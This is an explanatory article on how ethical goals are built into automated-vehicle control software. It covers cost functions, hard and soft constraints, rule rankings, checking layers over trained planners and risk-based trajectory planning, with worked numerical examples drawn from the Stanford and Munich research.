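# Engineering ethical behaviour into automated vehicles, and the limits of their control systems

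## How an automated vehicle decides, and where ethics enters

An automated vehicle is one whose computer performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Its engineers must specify in software how close it may come to a cyclist, when it may cross a painted line, and what it should do when a collision looks certain. Human drivers settle these things by habit, often in a fraction of a second. Engineering ethical behaviour into automated vehicles means turning moral and legal duties into steering and braking commands.

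Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, and his students have written about the ethics of automated driving. They also take cars to race tracks to study what happens when the tyres are close to losing their grip. His laboratory is associated with the argument that the two subjects belong together, because a car's physical limits determine which collisions are unavoidable. It is less clear how much this matters for the automated vehicles now carrying passengers, since many of their failures have had other causes.

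### From the sensors to the steering

Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers designed it. The domain also determines which law applies. In the United States, each state writes its own traffic code. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes wrote with engineers at Ford, starts from the code in force where the vehicle will drive.

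Suppose such a car is driving down a city street, inside its domain, with a line of parked cars on its right. A man is standing between two of them.

Cameras, radar and a laser scanner record the scene as pixels and distance measurements, and perception software has to work out that one cluster of them is a person. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) sets a street with parked cars beside a laser scanner's view of the same street, to show how far the vehicle's information differs from a driver's. The software may also miss things that a driver would use, such as which way a pedestrian is facing. Its output is a probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a vehicle that must decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90% probability that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% probability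 that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that its own blind spot is clear.

The 70% in that example comes from the next step, prediction. No sensor can measure what the man between the parked cars will do, so the software computes a range of positions he might occupy, which usually widens the further ahead it looks. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner in simulation whose predictions are bell curves around an expected path, shown in the paper's illustrations reaching 2 seconds ahead. In Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018), Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer who worked on aircraft collision avoidance before cars, explained why a vehicle needs this step. An aircraft can stay very safe by manoeuvring whenever another aircraft appears, but a car on a two-lane road constantly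 passes traffic that could hit it in less than a second, so it has to rely on an estimate that the other driver will stay in his lane.

The motion planner uses these predictions to choose a path and a speed for the next several seconds. It searches for the trajectory that best meets criteria set by its designers, such as keeping clear of people, obeying the traffic code and giving a smooth ride. The period it considers, called the planning horizon, is generally about 10 seconds according to D'Amato and colleagues. At 50 km/h, the car covers roughly 140 m in that time. A longer horizon would rely on predictions about other people that are close to guesswork. With a short horizon, a trajectory can look acceptable for the whole period but lead to a collision just after it. D'Amato and colleagues therefore require any emergency manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule to end with the car back within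 the rules or in a safe state.

Suppose the plan is to slow to 35 km/h and move half a metre to the left. Gerdes and Thornton describe two ways of turning such a plan into commands, which work together. In feedforward control, the software uses a model of the vehicle to calculate the steering angle that should produce the half-metre shift, and applies it without waiting for an error to appear. In feedback control, the software measures where the car went and corrects the difference. If a crosswind leaves the car 10 cm off its path, feedback adds a little steering to bring it back. The quality of feedforward control depends on how well the model represents the grip of the tyres.

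By now the man may have moved, so the cycle repeats many times a second. A common method is model predictive control, which Tolksdorf and colleagues also use. The software predicts and optimises the vehicle's motion over a short horizon, applies only the first command, then starts again with fresh measurements.

Current systems do not always keep these steps separate. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) describes one large model at the American robotaxi company that combines camera, lidar (laser scanner) and radar data and produces both predictions about other road users and driving actions. Some competitors rely increasingly on a single "end-to-end" system, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In its pure form, such a network takes in raw pixels and puts out steering commands. Waymo (2026) objects that engineers can hardly trace how such a network reaches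 a decision, and it has added a separate onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its main system proposes. Waymo is comparing its own product with its rivals', but the difficulty is real and bears on ethics. An engineer can look up the number that sets how much room a pedestrian gets in a planner with written criteria, but a pure end-to-end network has no such number. Anyone who wants the car to leave more room has to change the training or add an external check.

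### Three theories and a runaway tram

The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton draw on three ethical theories from philosophy. Consequentialism means judging an act by its outcome, and they connect it with costs that a planner minimises. Duty-based, or deontological, ethics means judging an act by whether it keeps to certain rules, even when breaking one would have turned out better, and they connect it with constraints that the planner must respect. Virtue ethics means asking what a person of good character would do, and it enters as differences of emphasis between vehicles. An automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, as a good chauffeur does, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians, in the spirit of a doctor's oath to do no harm.

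Most public discussion has started with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs into the road just before a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or steer into the side of the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

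Goodall lists several ways in which this scenario is unrealistic. It allows only two options, although a real car could brake and swerve part of the way in case the child moves. It assumes that the outcome of each option is certain and that the vehicle has complete information about its surroundings. It is also very improbable. He still finds it useful for testing a proposed ethical scheme, much as engineers test a design against extreme loads.

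Manufacturers have tended to reply that they program vehicles to be safe and do not address trolley problems. Gerdes accepts this point in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), but adds that the car would still behave in some way if a collision became unavoidable, whether somebody designed that behaviour or it emerged from the other rules. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to a trained network than to a planner with written rules. The rarity of such cases is a reason to spend less time on them, but the question of what the car would do remains.

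### Choices in ordinary traffic

The more common ethical choices are small, such as how closely to follow another car. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state traffic laws, forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". D'Amato and colleagues point out that a human driver can work with that wording, but a planner needs a number. At 50 km/h, a one-second gap is about 14 m and a two-second gap about 28 m. The shorter gap leaves less room if the car in front brakes hard, while the longer one takes up more road and encourages other drivers to cut in.

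Leaving room for a pedestrian raises the same kind of question. Goodall asks how large the buffer should be, and whether it should change with the person's behaviour or physical attributes. On a narrow street, extra room on one side brings the car nearer to whoever is on the other. He illustrates this with a patent for positioning an automated vehicle within its lane. The vehicle is on a motorway between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it moves towards the small car to lower the total expected harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and the drivers of small cars would not have been asked whether they accept this.

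On a street with parked cars, the law sets a speed limit and also requires a speed that is prudent given "actual and potential hazards". A car covers nearly 14 m per second at 50 km/h and a little over 8 m at 30 km/h. Slowing down protects a child who might be behind the next van, but it delays everyone in the car and in the queue behind it by a few seconds. Someone has to decide how much delay that protection justifies.

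*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports how 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, responded to a case of this kind. An automated vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but no legal passing zone is in sight. The experts consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the traffic rule and treated compliance as dependent on context. The researchers found their first participants through professional contacts and the rest by referral, so the answers indicate which reasons specialists recognise but do not represent public opinion.

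Planning software also distributes risk when nobody is breaking any rule. In one simulated left turn at a T-junction, Tolksdorf and colleagues changed only whose risk the planner counted. The car turned before the approaching traffic arrived when the planner counted only the risk to its own vehicle, but stopped and let a vehicle pass first when it also counted the risk to others. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call this distribution of risk a continuous trolley problem in regular traffic and argue that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not eliminate it.

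Much of this work uses the methods of ordinary safety engineering, but engineers cannot determine by measurement whether the truck driver or the driver of the small car should carry the extra risk. Software also applies such choices more widely than any one driver could. A person who habitually passes cyclists 20 cm too close endangers the cyclists on his own route, whereas software with the same fault affects every vehicle that runs it. Goodall notes that at this scale any imbalance in risk becomes an imbalance in actual crashes, resulting from decisions that programmers may have made years earlier.

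### How the two subjects met at Stanford

According to Gulf News' 2015 article *Erecting the ethics barrier for autonomous driving*, Gerdes at first saw no need for philosophy. Cars with a robot's reflexes and precision looked set to drastically reduce the roughly 33,000 deaths a year on American roads, and that seemed moral enough to him. About three years before the article, George Bekey, who had worked on the book *Robot Ethics* with the philosopher Patrick Lin, emailed him about the subject. Gerdes initially thought it seemed "a bit of a fringe topic".

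He changed his mind, and Lin, who teaches at California Polytechnic State University, spent a year in the laboratory. Stanford CIS's *Would You Pull the Trolley Switch?* recounts that Lin usually brought up the trolley problem early to show engineers that more sophisticated engineering does not settle every question. He found that few of them understood the difference between programming a car to act ethically and programming it to obey the law strictly. Gerdes was more optimistic, and WardsAuto reported that he told a conference near Detroit that engineers and philosophers could talk to each other much better than anyone had expected.

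As part of the same laboratory's routine, Gerdes took his students and their cars once a month to Thunderhill Raceway, four hours north of Stanford, and required every student to learn to drive fast laps themselves. Sarah Thornton, his co-author on the 2016 chapter, spun out twice while learning. To explain the practice, the Gulf News article paraphrases Gerdes as believing that anyone who wants to automate driving needs to understand it at its most extreme, but it gives no argument for this. Gerdes and Thornton give part of one in the 2016 chapter. They write that careful control design could conceivably let automated cars avoid every collision that is physically possible to avoid, so that only the remaining collisions would pose a dilemma. They support this with the laboratory's own work on driving at the limits of handling.

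A test in the same article shows both interests at once. A driverless buggy approached a mock road crew of sawhorses and traffic cones on a closed street. It could stay behind a double yellow line or cross it to avoid the crew. It did neither properly, veering at the last moment and nearly hitting the cones.

### A pedestrian on a two-lane road

D'Amato and colleagues use a similar road in their worked example, with a person in place of the cones. They give no speeds or distances, but adding some figures makes the example specific enough to test the different approaches against each other.

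A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. A pedestrian steps out 14 m ahead, and the car cannot stop before it reaches her. A hard swerve of 2 m can just clear her, but it takes the car across the line. In version A the oncoming lane is empty, and in version B a car is coming.

The case states that the vehicle cannot stop in time but can only just swerve clear. These are technical claims, not moral ones, and they depend on the delay before the brakes act, the grip between tyres and road, and how much of that grip the software can use. With a different car, or the same car in the rain, the choice might be different, or there might be no choice to make.

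## Ethical goals written as costs and constraints

A planner with written criteria can deal with the pedestrian and the double yellow line only if both are expressed mathematically. Gerdes and Thornton take the mathematics from optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for guiding rockets. The designer writes a cost function, which is a formula that scores every possible manoeuvre, and a list of constraints, which are conditions that a manoeuvre must meet. The computer then looks for the lowest score among the manoeuvres that meet every constraint, so a low score cannot make up for breaking one. In Gerdes and Thornton's scheme, the cost function corresponds to consequences and the constraints to duties.

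### What a cost function weighs

Their first example involves no ethics at all. A car should follow a chosen path without jerking the wheel, and its cost function is:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

J is the total cost, which the controller tries to minimise. The controller picks N moments in the near future and predicts the car's distance from the path at each one, e(i), with i running from 1 to N. Squaring this distance makes an error of 40 cm count sixteen times as much as an error of 10 cm. δ is the steering angle, so δ(j+1) − δ(j) is the change in angle from one moment to the next. The vertical bars make a change to the left count as much as a change to the right. This second sum has N − 1 terms, one for each interval. C₁ and C₂ are the weights on the two sums. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

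Engineers can add an ethical goal to a controller's cost function as another weighted term. One approach gives each object on the road a hazard value and steers along the path with the least total hazard. Gibson and Crooks described human driving in roughly this way in 1938, and engineers later built controllers that treat obstacles like electric charges or surround the car with virtual bumpers.

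The designer still has to decide whose hazard counts. Gerdes and Thornton point out that if a car minimises damage to everyone, it may sometimes injure its own occupant more severely to spare others, which buyers are unlikely to welcome. A car that mainly protects its occupants might give pedestrians little weight, because hitting a pedestrian generally hurts the people inside less than hitting another car. Either way, the software would have to predict injuries from poor information. They conclude that one cost function cannot capture all of a vehicle's ethics, but they still use costs for goals that a designer can reasonably trade against each other.

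### The trouble with very large weights

Setting a very large penalty for hitting a pedestrian can make a car's steering erratic. Suppose the planner squares the distance in metres by which the car enters a pedestrian's safety margin and multiplies the result by 1,000,000 to get the penalty, while delay and discomfort together add a few dozen points. An intrusion of 1 cm then adds 100 points. Sensors easily misjudge a position by 1 cm, so the total can change from one cycle to the next by more than all the other penalties combined, and the steering may jump as a result. Mathematicians call such a problem poorly conditioned, meaning that a tiny change in the data produces a large change in the answer. Gerdes and Thornton warn that poor conditioning can lead to rapidly changing commands or extreme actions.

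They see the same difficulty in Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly failing to believe is so great. Suppose a planner attaches a million-point penalty to hitting a child, and a shadow has one chance in 10,000 of being a child. The shadow adds 100 points to the expected cost of driving on, so the car keeps braking for shadows.

For collisions they therefore prefer an absolute constraint. The planner considers only paths that stay clear of people, vehicles and other obstacles. As long as one such path exists, comfort cannot outweigh avoiding a collision, however abrupt the steering has to be. A double yellow line can also be a constraint on where the car may go, and the car's physical limits, such as its braking capability and turning radius, can be constraints too.

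### When no manoeuvre meets every condition

Suppose the oncoming lane is empty in the pedestrian example, and the designer has made both avoiding the pedestrian and not crossing the line hard constraints. No manoeuvre satisfies every constraint, so the problem is infeasible. If the solver only reports this, the car continues at 50 km/h with no new command. Each rule the designer adds makes infeasibility more likely.

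The usual remedy is a slack variable, a number s that measures how far the car breaks a rule. The designer allows the car to go s metres over the line and adds ρ · s to the cost, where ρ is the penalty per metre. While the car obeys the rule, s is zero. The line is now a soft constraint, and with a much higher penalty on hitting the pedestrian, the car swerves across the empty lane. Slack only helps with rules that the car is able to break. Physical limits such as tyre grip stay hard, and they determine when the car has to break one of the other rules.

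Engineers also use slack variables for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Lane-Keeping Control of Autonomous Vehicles Through a Soft-Constrained Iterative LQR* (Lee, 2023) adds them to a lane-keeping controller to steady its steering, because jittery commands can make a vehicle unstable.

A soft constraint can exactly reproduce a hard one if the penalty grows in proportion to the breach and ρ exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the rest of the cost would fall if the designer relaxed the rule slightly. When ρ is higher than that, breaking the rule adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the cost.

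Suppose a box lies at the edge of the lane, and the car can just squeeze past without touching the centre line. Moving x metres over the line, up to 1 m, makes the pass more comfortable. The discomfort score is 40(1 − x)², which falls from 40 points at the line to zero a metre beyond it. Right at the line it falls at a rate of 80 points per metre, so the multiplier on the hard constraint is 80. With a linear penalty, ρx, and ρ = 40, the car goes half a metre over, where the penalty for going further starts to outweigh the gain in comfort. With any ρ above 80 it stays on its own side, as a hard constraint would require. With a squared penalty, ρx², the car always crosses the line, by 40/(40 + ρ) metres. That is 9 cm for ρ = 400 and still about 1 cm for ρ = 4,000.

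This guarantee holds fully only for convex problems, in which a solution better than all those near it is also the best overall. Avoiding an obstacle is usually not a convex problem, because the car can pass on the left or right. The multiplier then applies only to small departures from one route, not to switching to the other.

The multiplier also changes with the scene. A penalty of 200 per metre works as an absolute rule where obedience adds 80 points per metre to the rest of the cost function, but the car will break the rule where obedience adds 300. When the car physically cannot obey every rule, the weights determine only which rule it breaks and by how much.

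### Three rules about collisions

To rank the penalties, Gerdes and Thornton adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or a cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule.
3. It should not hit anything else, unless avoiding this would break one of the first two.

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm people, so software that follows it would need some concept of harm. Gerdes and Thornton replace harm with collisions, so the vehicle only has to sort objects into categories. They thought this was possible with the sensors of 2016, though they acknowledged that the software would sometimes misclassify objects. With this change, the car also no longer has to sacrifice itself in an accident that would not otherwise have involved it. They accept that the outcome will occasionally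 be worse for society as a whole, for instance when the car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They suggest that people might tolerate this in return for clear rules.

The rules rank pedestrians above vehicles, so the automated car swerves into an oncoming car to avoid a pedestrian. This result is uncomfortable because the oncoming car may be carrying a family and, if both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, they meet at a closing speed of 100 km/h. The rules do not count the occupants separately from the car, and they ignore the speed of impact. An estimate of likely injury would account for both, but it would bring back the guesswork that Gerdes and Thornton wanted to avoid.

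Broad categories can also leave a choice open. In AIhub's post *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a dog runs into the road while another car approaches. The driver can cross to the other side, hit the dog, or leave the road and perhaps hit some trees. The three rules forbid hitting the oncoming car, but the dog and the trees both count as "anything else", so the rules give no basis for choosing between them.

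Slack penalties only approximate the ranking. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points per metre for entering a pedestrian's safety margin and 1,000 for entering another vehicle's. The planner will enter the pedestrian's margin by 5 cm, for a penalty of 500 points, to avoid entering the vehicle's by 60 cm, for a penalty of 600. A bigger gap between the penalties prevents more of these trade-offs, but it requires the very large weights that constraints were meant to avoid.

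### Traffic law and the double-parked van

Gerdes and Thornton consider a fourth rule, that the car must obey traffic law unless this conflicts with the other three. They doubt that this rule belongs among the duties, because people drive a few miles per hour over the limit and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Google's early self-driving cars had difficulty at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest treating collision avoidance as a duty and traffic law as a cost, though Gerdes later told Stanford HAI that only the need to avoid a collision justifies breaking the law.

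They simulated a car approaching an obstacle that blocked its lane, with an oncoming lane on the left and a shoulder on the right. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car stopped behind the obstacle and could not continue, which made the obstacle larger for the traffic behind. With soft constraints and a low penalty on the left boundary, as in a passing zone, the car went round on the left. A hard constraint against hitting vehicles meant it did this only when no traffic was coming. Where poor visibility made the left lane too dangerous, they kept its penalty high and let the car use the shoulder if that was safe.

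Suppose a car is behind a double-parked van. Waiting has a cost of 100 points for the delay, and passing would take the car 2 m over a double yellow line with nothing coming. If the penalty for crossing the line is 30 points per metre, passing has a cost of 60, so the car passes. At 60 points per metre, the cost of passing is 120, and the car waits. The decision changes at 50 points per metre. This threshold corresponds to the multiplier, although here the car chooses between two manoeuvres and gains nothing by going only 10 cm over the line. If a queue forms behind the car and the cost of waiting rises to 150, the car passes even at 60 points per metre.

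The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. *Lane-Deviation Penalty for Autonomous Avoidance Maneuvers* (Anistratov, Olofsson and Nielsen, 2018) uses a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to shorten the time a car spends outside its lane during an avoidance manoeuvre. The penalty for being 2 m over the line may be little more than the penalty for being 1 m over, so the planner can reduce the total more by returning to the lane quickly than by swerving less widely.

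The choice between 30 and 60 often falls to the engineer who tunes the controller, and Gerdes was uneasy about this. In HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?*, he argues that traffic codes should reflect how people actually drive, so that programmers do not have to decide between what is safe and what is legal. In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, Németh (2023) likewise insists that people must choose the ethical concept and that control design cannot do it for them. His own controller draws on principles of Protestant ethics and favours clear rules and predictable motion. He also cites a comparison of academic papers with industry reports, in which the companies favoured designs with the lowest risk of liability. A manufacturer that sets the number alone may therefore choose it to limit its own exposure to lawsuits.

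Asking experts helps, but what specialists told Suryana and colleagues about passing a cyclist does not specify a penalty per metre. A legislature could not simply set the penalty at 50 either, because only the ratio between the penalty and the cost of waiting affects the car, and a manufacturer could comply and then halve or double the cost of waiting. A law would have to regulate behaviour that an outsider can observe, such as how far ahead the car must be able to see before it crosses and how long it must wait first.

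### Tests on a closed road

*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) moved the double yellow line scenario from simulation to a real car. Thornton ran an automated vehicle along an obstructed two-lane road under different settings of a steering controller that used model predictive control. She drew on virtue ethics to choose the relative weights of path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law.

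New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* covers the Stanford project and describes a car meeting an obstacle that blocks half its lane. Thornton explains that if the line is a strict constraint, the car must stop completely. If the designer allows a crossing but keeps it as small as possible, the car passes very close to the obstacle, which she describes as "very uncomfortable for the occupant in the passenger seat". With more freedom, the car moves well into the other lane and leaves the obstacle plenty of room. Stopping in the road for a stray cardboard box can be dangerous too. The buggy that nearly hit the traffic cones in front of a reporter in 2015 also ended up between obeying the line and crossing it. A weighted sum can easily produce such a compromise, which may be worse than either of the manoeuvres it lies between.

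These trials show that a designer's view of traffic law can visibly change how the same car drives on the same road, but they give no reason to prefer one of the three results. To choose among them, Thornton turned to value sensitive design, a method that Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. The method combines conceptual work on whose values are at stake, empirical work with the people concerned, and technical work on how a design helps or hinders those values. Designers repeat this work as they learn more.

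In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) applied a modified version of value sensitive design to a pedestrian crossing hidden behind another vehicle. They turned three values (safety, legality and mobility) into specifications for a speed controller. The controller treats the crossing as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. It uses sensor data to update the probability that somebody is crossing, and selects the speed with the highest expected total reward. They ran it in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's dissertation adds a second round of design and testing.

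A preprint from the same year, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), gives the numbers behind such a controller. The simulation used a two-lane road modelled on one at Stanford, with a large parked vehicle hiding part of the crossing. The software divided the road ahead into small tiles, marked each as free, occupied or unobservable, and then chose a speed between 0% and 100% of the desired speed, in steps of 10%. It earned 100 points for completing the route, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for going faster than 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) without being able to see a pedestrian crossing.

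She compared three designs. An idealised car with perfect knowledge of the pedestrian's position yielded correctly. A simple baseline slowed in proportion to the number of unobservable tiles, but it sped up again after passing the parked vehicle and narrowly missed the hidden pedestrian. The reward-based controller was too cautious. It slowed to about 2 m/s and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to get round. When the pedestrian was in plain view, the baseline stopped properly, and the reward-based controller barely got past the parked vehicle before stopping at the crossing.

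Thornton called these results preliminary, and the simulated pedestrian always stood still. The car got stuck because its steering planner looked ahead over a distance that depended on speed, and at 2 m/s this was too short to contain a path round the other vehicle. The caution in the reward scheme combined with an unrelated feature of the steering software to produce behaviour that nobody had chosen, and that a reviewer would not have foreseen from the reward values of 100, 50 and 5 alone.

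Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that design choices in this kind of mathematics matter far more morally than trolley cases do, and Thornton's numbers support her argument. The penalty for speeding past a blind spot is a tenth of the penalty for failing to yield, and that ratio would affect how the car approached every hidden crossing. Value sensitive design makes such a choice explicit but does not settle it. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) include prioritising values, tensions between values, and power among the method's eight "grand challenges".

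### Ranking rules without weights

A designer can avoid some of these numbers by ranking the rules directly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a system, which they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the supplier Aptiv. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the ranking is complete, the planner in effect compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break a tie on the rules above it.

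No situation is infeasible for the system, because even when every available outcome is terrible, one of them is the least bad. The designers therefore pay special attention to how they measure violations of each rule. A speed rule that gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it is of little use once the car has to speed, because 46 km/h and 90 km/h score the same. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed.

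In the pedestrian example, when the oncoming lane is empty, a rulebook gives the same result as soft constraints. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses. The results may differ when another car is coming. Censi and colleagues tested a planner by giving it false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s, with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s². When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there.

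A ranking by fault might keep the car in its lane and let it hit the pedestrian, if the law blamed her for stepping out. Gerdes and Thornton's first rule would send it into the oncoming car. nuTonomy's illustrative hierarchy puts human safety above everything else, so the result would depend on how its designers ranked harm to people against fault. The collision in the test was unavoidable only because braking was limited to 3.5 m/s². At that rate, the car needs nearly 13 m to stop from 9.5 m/s. At 8 m/s², which good tyres can achieve on a dry road, it needs less than 6 m.

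In a second test, the car overtook a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when the clearance rule ranked above the lane rule, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when the order was reversed. Thornton's double-line trials involved a similar choice, but here the designer makes it by swapping two rules and does not need to set a penalty per metre.

Strict ranking also has drawbacks. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car will cross the lane boundary by any distance to gain the last missing centimetre of clearance. With the double-parked van, a planner always passes if it ranks being blocked as worse than crossing the line, and never passes if the ranking is reversed. Neither ranking accounts for the length of the queue unless a designer writes a threshold into one of the rules, and somebody must choose that number too.

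A ranking also uses weights where several rules share a rank. For a lane change near a junction, Censi and colleagues added the penalty for changing lanes too late to a penalty for sharp turning multiplied by a constant, and changing the constant changed the path. Ranking still scales better than weighting as the number of rules grows. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. If those groups were weighted instead, with a factor of ten between neighbouring groups, the top penalty would be 100 billion times the bottom one.

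Censi and colleagues hold, more firmly than most engineers, that national or global regulation should set priorities for safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers should settle only the details below that level. A ranking suits this arrangement better than a table of weights because people can argue about whether clearance matters more than lane keeping without knowing what the numerical weights mean.

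### Trained planners and checking layers

Costs, constraints and rulebooks all require a planner whose criteria engineers can inspect and edit. With a pure end-to-end network, engineers shape the criteria through training instead. If they train the network to imitate human drivers, how strongly it avoids crossing a double yellow line depends on those drivers' habits. If they use reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error, they write rewards and penalties much like Thornton's. But the network learns to score well over its training scenes, and nothing guarantees that it will avoid the penalised behaviour in a new one, so a rule that would be a hard constraint in an ordinary planner becomes a strong tendency.

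Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, identify opaque decision-making as one of the main difficulties in building autonomous systems and warn that the values in such a system may prove harmful in use. Engineers can still measure those values by observing the system's behaviour. They could show the network hundreds of simulated double-parked vans, vary the width of the detour and the length of the wait, and record when the vehicle pulls out. This would give the implied weight on each metre of detour, relative to waiting, for those scenes, though the weight might be different in the rain or behind a lorry.

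Companies can also put a rule-based checking layer over a trained planner, as Waymo does. The layer compares a proposed path with the predicted positions of other road users and tests it against fixed limits. If the path fails, the vehicle uses another one or falls back on a prepared response such as braking.

A correctly programmed layer can guarantee that the car never sets out on a path that, according to the layer's information, breaks the written rules. Whether the car then keeps to those rules depends on the sensors having detected everyone who matters, other people moving within the predicted range, and the tyres delivering the braking that the layer assumes. If the sensors miss a child, the calculation leaves that child out, and on ice the car may be unable to follow a path that passed the check. If the layer relies on the same perception software as the planner, one error can cause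 both to fail.

Censi and colleagues propose a similar split. The car learns things such as normal clearance from local driving data, but fixed safety rules rank above whatever it learns. They claim that this never compromises safety, even if somebody tampers with the data. The ranking does stop a learned preference from overriding a safety rule, but it does not protect against a mistake about where the pedestrian is.

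A checking layer also leaves many ethical choices to the network. The written rules may allow both waiting behind the double-parked van and passing it on an empty road, in which case the layer approves whichever the network proposes. Tighter rules would settle more of these choices, but they would also reject more harmless paths, and a car that keeps stopping obstructs the traffic behind it. In the case of the pedestrian and the oncoming car, no path passes the check. The fallback then has to accept one collision or the other, so its designers still need to rank the collisions or assign penalties to them.

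## Measuring risk and sharing it between people

A planner that scores each manoeuvre by the harm it is likely to cause can account for the speed of impact and the number of people in the other vehicle, which a ranking of collisions by category leaves out. It calculates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm expected from that collision. With harm on a scale from 0 to 1, a 50% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.02 carries the same risk, 0.01, as a 1% chance of a collision with the maximum harm.

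The planner then has a number for each person under every manoeuvre and needs a rule for comparing one set of numbers with another.

### How a possible collision becomes a number

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich. A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is. The software then calculates the probability that the automated vehicle will collide with another road user at each moment of a planned path. This calculation leaves out errors in the sensors and in the vehicle's own steering.

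To estimate harm, the software first calculates how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. For party A hitting party B, the change is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of the change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by just over 2 km/h. If two identical cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, each car's speed changes by 50 km/h.

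A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 towards 1 as Δv grows. c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who have nothing around them to absorb the impact. H is the estimated probability that the crash causes a serious injury or worse, meaning level 3 or higher on a medical scale from 1 to 6. A risk of 0.10 therefore means roughly a 10% chance of such an injury. If a path endangers the same person at several moments, the planner uses the highest risk among those moments, because the chances are not independent and adding them would count the same danger repeatedly.

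The model ignores damage to property. Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the model can assign the same value to a fatal injury and a badly broken leg. Treating the two as equal is a moral judgement, even though a car probably could not predict the difference in a fraction of a second.

### The smallest total, and the motorcyclist's helmet

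The simplest rule is to add up everyone's risk and choose the manoeuvre with the smallest total. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes how this would work. Suppose a deer is standing in the road and a truck is following the car. If the car brakes hard, the truck driver may not notice in time, but if the car doesn't brake hard, the deer may still move away. Risk analysis lets the car weigh the probability of each outcome against its severity. When a crash is unavoidable, the car can use models of crash severity to choose the least harmful option. The method works in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies, a computer can carry it out, and it counts everyone's injuries equally.

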